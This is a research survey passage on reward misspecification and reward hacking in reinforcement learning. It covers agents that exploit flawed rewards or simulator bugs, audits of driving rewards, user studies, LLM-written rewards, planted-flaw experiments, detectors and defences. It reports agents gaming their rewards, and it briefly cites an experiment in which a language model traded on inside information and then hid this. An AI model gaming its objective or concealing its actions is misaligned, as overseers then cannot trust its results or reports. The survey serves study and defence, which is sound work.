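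Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), who organised the contest, analysed the finalists' recorded games in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. They found that some entries rarely left the first level, which they describe as an intentional restriction. No entry won the game, so teams were ranked by median score. This gave them a reason to keep weak characters away from dangerous monsters, even though many of those characters then starved. The best neural entry learned only how to fight, and hand-written rules determined when it would fight, eat or explore. At least some entries therefore stayed on the first level because people chose to exploit the score, rather than because a network had learned to.

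The score is still a tempting proxy because it generally rises with good play. Winning human games average 6.98 million points, while the contest's best agent has a median of 5,300. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately keep their score low.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, in which tens of thousands of actions can pass before the first real success. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for each screen that differed from every stored screen by more than a set threshold. The agent quickly left the starting room, then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the animated water, flowers and people walking about there kept combining into screens that counted as new, so the agent earned more reward by standing there than by travelling to the next town.

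A reward learned from human judgments can also be misspecified. In a 2017 experiment, people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which the hand looked closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, so the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

The Lego case comes from a paper outside the collection, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The team trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Random movements almost never achieve this, so the team added shaping rewards. The published version gives 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for stacking it. While designing these rewards, the team once calculated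 the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face, so the agent flipped the brick instead of stacking it.

Popov and colleagues also encountered two lesser-known failures in the same project. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held the brick without ever stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. This failure resembles Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, with the grasp as the instrumental goal.

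### Flaws in the environment

In 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable blocks, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it.

After the researchers closed off the space, the teams of agents developed the tactics the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading doorways and using ramps to climb over walls. The teams then learned to exploit errors in the simulator's physics. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

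The StarCraft benchmark also had an environment flaw. Jakob Foerster describes early experiments without the shaped reward, in which agents received only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and so gained nothing from regrown shields. The reward rose during training, and the team took this for progress. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently. The team could not see this from the reward curve because the units really were winning battles.

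Simulated walking robots usually train with a height limit that ends the attempt when the torso drops too low. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the limit to see what would happen while they searched for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground nearly all the time. But the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the floor. It's debatable whether this counts as a failure, since the search was for unusual gaits. But it shows how much of the usual meaning of "walk" depended on a rule that engineers had added mainly to save computing time and stabilise learning.

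*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a controller trained entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom, which the network had learned from 10,000 recordings of random play. The controller had to dodge fireballs and was rewarded for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which happens in the real game. The controller also had access to the imitation's internal state, which made these errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolutionary search, so the weakness is not limited to reinforcement learning.

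### What the researchers changed

| Case | Repair | Part changed |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | None reported | None |
| StarCraft shields | A patch, without details | Not stated |
| NetHack | A separate measure of progress | Evaluation |
| Pokémon | A higher threshold for "new" screens | Reward |
| Robot hand | Visual cues to depth in the scene | Judges' observations |
| Lego brick | A fuller definition of stacking, proposed later | Reward |
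| Hide-and-seek, running away | Outer walls and a penalty for leaving | Environment and reward |
| StarCraft, leaving the area | No takeover by the built-in AI | Environment |
| Humanoid | None needed for the experiment | None |
| Doom | More randomness in the imitated game | Environment |

Fixing a problem also tests the diagnosis. When Whidden raised the threshold, the agent stopped watching the flowers and explored the rest of the map, good evidence that the animations had caused the problem. OpenAI suggested remedies for CoastRunners, including human demonstrations and feedback, but did not report trying them on the game, so its explanation is very plausible but rests on observing the boat's behavior.

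A reward can be changed by editing a single number, but it is easy to leave something out. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. The StarCraft patch seems to have been incomplete. The benchmark scales its rewards so that a battle should return at most 20, but *SMAClite* (2023) notes that the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. The agents could therefore still earn reward for removing the same shield twice.

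Popov and colleagues avoided the need for the shaping reward by starting each practice attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller, so the arm often began close to the goal. It learned to stack in about a million steps with a reward for stacking alone, which left no grasping reward to exploit. This method requires a controller or a person who can already do at least part of the task. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, later trained real robots to stack objects using only the robots' own experience, without a simulator or demonstrations.

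Environment repairs tend to close one route at a time, as the hide-and-seek researchers discovered when box surfing followed the new walls. The Doom repair was more general. Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitated game less predictable by raising a setting called the temperature, so that a trick relying on one exact error no longer worked reliably. They trained a controller at each setting and compared its average survival in the imitation with its survival in the real game:

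| Temperature | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers that looked almost perfect in training were no better than chance. At a randomness setting of 0.10, the imitated monsters never fired, so a high score took no special trick. An intermediate setting worked best, because too much randomness made the imitation too hard to learn from. Doom is the best-documented of the cases because readers can see from these figures how far the training score and the real result diverged.

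Changing observations can mean changing what the human judges see or what the agent sees. For the robot hand, the researchers made the learned reward more accurate by giving the judges a better view, without changing the agent's task. For Pokémon, Dharna and colleagues consider changing what the agent sees. If the agent received the label "flowers" instead of moving pixels, the animation would not count as new, but the labels might contain another source of endless novelty.

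Engineers can also prevent an unwanted strategy by removing the actions it depends on. In a project with physicists in Lausanne, DeepMind researchers trained a network to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team removed those coils from the network's available actions and retrained it successfully.

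In NetHack, researchers have kept the flawed reward but improved how they measure progress. Hambro and colleagues called for a metric closer to real progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on changes in the game score, but also reports a progress measure derived from human games. An agent trained this way may still camp, but the added measure keeps researchers from mistaking camping for success.

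A stronger learner later exposed another flaw in NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and added a reward derived from a language model's judgements of progress. Surprised that the agent succeeded 40% of the time, they examined its games. It had stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and eaten it. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing its appearance. Sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted this. Earlier algorithms tested on the same task had never found the trick.

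### The same search finds good strategies

*AI Finds A Way* includes some success stories. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth, and commentators thought its operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go professionals have since changed how they play. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Strong players had associated such bets with bad play, but now make them more often.

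Krakovna and colleagues accept that exploiting a loophole can be "a good sign" for developers of learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can find unusual ways to reach a stated goal. They place the Go move known as Move 37 and the flipped brick on the same spectrum, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

Verification seems easier in games with a clear winner. AlphaGo's reward was winning and Libratus played for chips, so the proxy was nearly identical to the true objective, and a strange move that raised one also raised the other. In the brick-stacking task, anyone could check whether one brick was on top of the other. Verification is harder where nobody has written down everything that matters. The reactor's network satisfied its reward with a strategy that impressed the physicists, but only people who knew the machine could see the drawback.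 A rule that blocked every unfamiliar action would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked AlphaGo's Move 37.

### No matching reports from trading

None of the 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* concerns a trading policy. The closest example in the paper is an experiment that Dharna and colleagues mention only to explain why they excluded it. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to act as a stock trader in a simulated company, and it traded on inside information and then tried to hide this. The experiment was a staged test of a language model rather than a report of a policy that learned to exploit a profit-based reward.

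The lack of trading cases is weak evidence that trading policies are free of such failures. Trading firms have little to gain from publishing their mistakes, and the call for stories went mainly to AI researchers. A bad trading policy is also harder to recognise than a boat going in circles. It may lose money because of a flawed reward, a change in the market or bad luck, and its orders could look much the same in all three cases.

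## Audits and user studies of how people write rewards

Unlike case reports, an audit can show how common flaws are in a defined set of rewards, including those that caused no visible trouble. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) audited rewards for self-driving cars. They gathered 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they wrote to the papers' authors for the missing information.

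### Eight checks on driving rewards

A reward that fails any of the first five checks below has a fault. The last three checks only give warnings.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | Ranking a crash above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
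| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Encouraging bad behaviour seen in trained policies | No blatant case |
| Missing attributes | Ignoring an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Counting one outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy looks good | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
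| Incomplete description | Leaving out part of the problem in the paper | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to avoid such side effects, but none of the eight papers in the detailed sample that used shaping discussed this or any other guarantee.

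The check for missing attributes is the most subjective. Knox and colleagues listed eight attributes that matter in driving, including fuel, passenger experience and obeying the law, and assumed that a reward needs all of them. Even an attribute that the reward includes can be hard to define. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

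### A crash, a completed trip and a parked car

Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than start a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns of both outcomes for nine of the reward functions they audited, and seven gave the crash the higher return. In one audited reward function, a car driving straight ahead at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 every tenth of a second. A collision subtracts 10, about what the car earns in a fifth of a second.

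A reward can rank these two outcomes correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with a return of 10 for a completed trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If a policy crashes on a fraction $q$ of its trips, its average return is

$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q.$$

This is above zero whenever $q$ is below 1/6, so the reward favours driving even for a policy that crashes on one trip in seven. At $q = 1/6$, the break-even point, the car completes five trips for each crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the car crashes once every 55 kilometres.

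To make parking the better choice above some tolerable crash rate $q^*$, the designer needs a crash penalty of

$$C = \frac{10(1-q^*)}{q^*}.$$

| Tolerable crash rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 6 | 50 |
| 1 trip in 100 | 990 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 99,990 |
| 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 9,999,990 |

Knox and colleagues suggest choosing such weights by giving every outcome a monetary value, as designers of trading rewards already do. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If a completed trip is worth $10 and every crash kills one person, driving breaks even at one crash in about 1.16 million trips.

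None of the nine rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, by a rough estimate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where that standard doesn't apply. The strictest reward penalized a collision by at least 500 and each tenth of a second on the road by only 0.1. Even under that reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable.

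A large penalty may teach the policy to stay still, like the warehouse robot that waited at a safe distance, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

The audit examined the reward functions, not how the trained cars drove. A policy that can complete its trips safely usually earns more than one that crashes, so a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked may still produce decent driving in good conditions. The flaw matters more when safe driving is impossible, such as on an icy road, because the car then earns more by crashing than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, so the trade-offs in training differed somewhat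 from those in the audit. The counts are good evidence about academic driving research of that period, but not about companies that deploy cars.

### Trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This would remove any blatant loophole, which may be why the audit found none. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward by the same trial and error.

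Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Their task was Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had about an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

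Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task, meaning that its best policy fell short on the real objective for at least one placement of food and water. Eleven of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only the easier, adjacent layouts would have missed the error.

Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was on its own, without working out how the rewards would add up. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy for these numbers stays at the water and drinks forever. It earns 0.3 at almost every step, whereas an agent that goes to the food may become thirsty far from the water and lose 1 at each step on the way back. The participant made the same error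 of rewarding a means as an end, even with only four numbers to set. Giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether people had *overfitted* their reward, meaning it suited one learning algorithm or setting but worked badly with others. They retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if an abandoned reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the three. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. In one case, the agent averaged about 28 steps without hunger per game when trained on an abandoned reward and 0.2 when trained on the submitted one.

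The 68% figure should be read with caution because a lead of 4 steps in a 200-step game was enough to count, and the test did not use the participants' own algorithm settings. It shows that people often discarded a reward that, under other settings, would have worked better than the one they submitted. It does not show that the submitted reward suited their own algorithm especially well.

A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence that overfitting is possible. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The rankings of 107 rewards that participants had written were also mostly unrelated across algorithms. A comparison of two algorithms is therefore unfair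 if someone tuned the reward for one of them.

Half of the participants got the reward wrong, even though they had relevant training and the task was simple, with a clear objective. Expertise alone is therefore not enough to prevent reward errors. The study covered only one small game, so its error rate can't be applied to robots or trading.

### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

Trial and error requires a new training run for each change to the reward. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a reward directly with a person's judgements. The person ranks several recorded runs, or gambles between runs, from best to worst. The designer then calculates each one's return and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

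$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the result if the runs compared start in the same way.

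In the driving example, suppose a person ranks four outcomes: a completed trip, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of a completed trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above parking under the reward, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

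Raising the crash penalty to 100 lowers the gamble's value to −1 and raises the coefficient to a perfect 1. Yet the reward still favours driving whenever the crash rate is below one in eleven. The coefficient covers only the options that the person ranked, and it counts every pair equally, however dangerous the mistake.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's true objective, which also determined which policies were better. A real expert's rankings would contain mistakes, so the benefit might be smaller.

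Setting the weights of a reward is harder than choosing between two finished rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

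The difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$ in a one-sided test). The group without the coefficient had a standard error of 20 percentage points, about the largest possible for five scores with that average, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The study supports the claim that the coefficient helps, but with groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

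Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Using the same 148 preferences, this led to landings on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% under the game's standard reward. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a reward they trained on preferences for faster laps produced a policy whose best laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 276 for the default reward. A reward trained on preferences for aggressive driving led to more collisions and more off-track driving than the default, but did not significantly improve finishing position.

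### Rewards written by language models

Language models have made trial and error much easier. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's code and a task description, and asked for 16 reward formulas. Their system trained a policy on each formula, scored the policies on a fixed task metric, and returned the best formula to GPT-4 with statistics from training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revised versions. The system ran five separate searches of five rounds each, so it could try up to 400 formulas per task. Its rewards beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

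Eureka used the same metric to select its rewards and to judge the final result, so the 83% measures success at raising that metric. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want. In one test, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid's running should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the new gait, which was slightly slower, to the one from Eureka's best automatic reward.

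A similar problem appeared outside robotics when *medR* (2026) tested reward code that language models had written for medical treatment. With a reward from GPT-5, a newer model, a policy for treating sepsis scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence, a sign that it achieved survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

Systems that generate many rewards must also compare them at the right time. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made copies of a partly trained robot-arm policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared their success. The rankings were unreliable while the policy was weak. For one set of model-written rewards, switching from one reward to another after a short warm-up raised the peak success score from 0.21 to 0.64. With another set, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.21. A system that rejects rewards after a brief early trial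 may therefore discard one that would be useful later.

Human judgement can replace or supplement the fixed metric. *REvolve* (2024) used human feedback to score model-written driving rewards. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined text instructions, human feedback and the preferences of a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The resulting racing agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level policy. Racing suits this approach because, unlike natural walking, it has lap times and finishing positions that give a clear check on the result.

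Automatic judges would need less human time. *RDA* (2026) has a vision-language model look at the policy's behaviour to diagnose failures, whereas Eureka gives its model only numbers. But these judges make many mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 such systems on robot manipulation. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging outcomes, where guessing would give 0.5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) found that diagnostics based on success rates raised false alarms on walking tasks, which have no single moment of success.

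## Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

Experimenters deliberately put flaws in rewards to see how the flaws affect a trained policy, which an audit of the reward can't show. They write down a true objective, train a policy on a proxy that differs from it in a known way, and score the policy on both. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, and later researchers have tested defences on the same simulated tasks.

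### Nine proxies in four environments

In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among many that imitate human drivers. In the epidemic task, it tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

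Pan and colleagues designed proxy rewards with three types of flaw. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right quantities but gives one too much or too little importance. A proxy with the wrong concept substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only some places or times. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on highways may push it onto local streets.

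For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
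| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for illness too small | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned policies. These included three of the four with wrong concepts and one of the four with wrong weights, but there are too few cases to show that one type is worse.

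### How the merging car learned to stop

The clearest case is the blocked on-ramp, which Laidlaw and colleagues also use as an example. Average speed is the proxy for short commutes. An autonomous car on the ramp observes its own position and speed and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front.

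The smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous car, which slightly slowed drivers on the main road. The larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Cars on the main road greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so the average speed rose even though the average commute became much longer.

Suppose that 20 cars drive along a 2-kilometre road at 25 metres per second when nobody merges, and that all 21 cars drive at 22 metres per second when one does. The average speed is 22 if the car merges and $20 \times 25 / 21 \approx 23.8$ if it stops on the ramp, so stopping scores higher on the proxy, average speed. But the average trip takes about 91 seconds if the car merges, and about 109 seconds if it waits on the ramp for ten minutes and then drives off.

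Pan and colleagues call this kind of switch a *phase transition*. Past a certain network size, the policy's behavior changes qualitatively, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops sharply. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. The larger networks were better at raising the reward they trained on, so poor training can't explain the drop.

### Longer training, finer control and better observations

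Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied three other measures of an agent's capability, each in a single task. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. In the traffic task, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy roughly constant. In the epidemic task, they increased random testing to give the policy better information about infections. The true reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the proxy.

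The last two results are weaker evidence that capability causes hacking, since the more capable agents did not score noticeably better on the proxy.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked, and found hacking even where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was negative only in the study's best-known example, the merging task with speed as the proxy. It was lower for trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training, as one would expect if training leads policies into situations where the two rewards disagree.

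### Harmless proxies and debatable failures

One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true objective was the game's score, which rises when the plane destroys enemies. Larger networks scored higher even though they shot less, because they steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

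Two of the five failures depend heavily on what counts as the true objective, and someone who cared mainly about health would prefer the "misaligned" policy in both. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit is worth about 4,200 units. At those prices, the safer treatment cost too much. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before they can see that many are ill.

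### What planting a flaw can show

A planted flaw gives better evidence about causes than a case report because the experimenter chooses the flaw. Pan and colleagues held each flawed reward fixed and varied the agent. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) varied the reward in 600 training runs across five custom environments. Rewards closely aligned with the true objective reduced hacking by 31.2% compared with poorly aligned ones. Frequent rewards reduced it by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, and complex formulas raised it by 9.4%. The benefit of frequent rewards is surprising because many of the case reports involve a shaping reward, and it may not hold outside these environments.

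Planted flaws may not resemble accidental ones. Researchers plant flaws they can already imagine, usually one at a time, in tasks where they can compute the true objective. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited often had several faults at once. Pan and colleagues' five failures in nine are therefore not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. A defence that works on a known flaw may also miss an unknown one.

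### A bad reward or an undertrained agent

An agent's bad behaviour doesn't by itself show that the reward favours it. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this with a grid of 25 cells. The goal is eight moves from the start and pays 10, each earlier move costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. A pit four moves away ends the attempt. It normally costs 10, but Jueng changed this to a payment of $p$. The returns for walking to the goal and to the pit are

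$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38,$$

$$0.95^3\, p - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.857\,p - 0.285.$$

The pit and the goal are worth the same at $p \approx 7.774$. With a reward of $p = 5$, the pit is worth only 4.0, so the best policy goes to the goal. With a reward of $p = 20$, the pit is worth 16.86, so the best policy goes into the pit.

Jueng trained ten agents on each version, using a table of values instead of a neural network, and every agent ended in a pit. With the payment of 5, the agents kept falling into the nearby pit before they could discover the goal, so better exploration could have prevented this. The agents trained with the payment of 20 had learned exactly what the reward favoured, so only their failure was reward hacking, though Jueng had at first classed both failures that way.

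The reward of 5 is still a mistake, since it makes falling into a pit better than wandering about. It left the best policy unchanged but misled the agents by making exploration harder, so correcting it would be another way to help them.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a task as large as a video game, but comparing the agent with a hand-written policy often settles the question. Here, a scripted walk to the goal collects more reward than the trained agent when the reward for the pit is 5, and less when it is 20.

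### Detecting misaligned policies

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a bad policy without seeing the true reward. The program compares the suspect policy with a *trusted policy*, a fairly small network that people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the same situation. One detector uses the average difference over the run and another uses the range. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

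| Planted flaw | Policies tested | Problematic | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector is reliable in every case, and a third, which averaged a different measure of distance, did no better than the first on any row. The samples are also tiny. The epidemic row compares 6 problematic policies with 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so each pair changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the test easier.

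Shihab and colleagues took a broader approach, combining six detectors for signs of reward hacking, such as odd action sequences or impossible scores. Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes from 15 environments and judged that 21.3% involved hacking. The combined detector had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. At those rates, 1,000 episodes with 213 cases of hacking would produce 174 correct alarms, 48 false alarms and 39 misses. The combined detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.800, compared with 0.696 for the best general-purpose anomaly detector.

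The two most useful of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective. Removing either one lowers the F1 score to about 0.76. Both detectors work only if the true objective can be measured during training, in which case a detector is less necessary.

### Defences and what they cost

A defence needs some information about where the reward might be wrong. The simplest defence penalises exploits the designer already knows. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. A standard agent covered dirt with rugs and delivered none. A second agent, penalised for covering dirt and for ending the run with dirt still in hand, used no rugs and delivered two pieces, with the same final sensor score as the first.

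The penalty may not be the only reason for the improvement. Only the second agent learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. It made two deliveries and, according to the study, ended the run holding a third piece of dirt. A hand-written honest policy did better, averaging 3.6 deliveries on 20 other layouts.

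*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead treats disagreement as a warning. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. If $\mu$ is the average value estimate and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ are the standard deviations of the estimates and the ratings, the agent picks the action with the highest

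$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}.$$

An action worth 4 with both deviations at 1 scores only 1.33. The formula works as intended only when $\mu$ is positive, because disagreement moves a negative score towards zero and makes a bad action look better.

In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward of 4, this method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard deep Q-network. Three more cautious algorithms made no improvement. But the simulated annotators disagreed most at the traps, so their ratings partly revealed where the traps were. Without those ratings, disagreement between the value estimates still reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4 in a smaller test.

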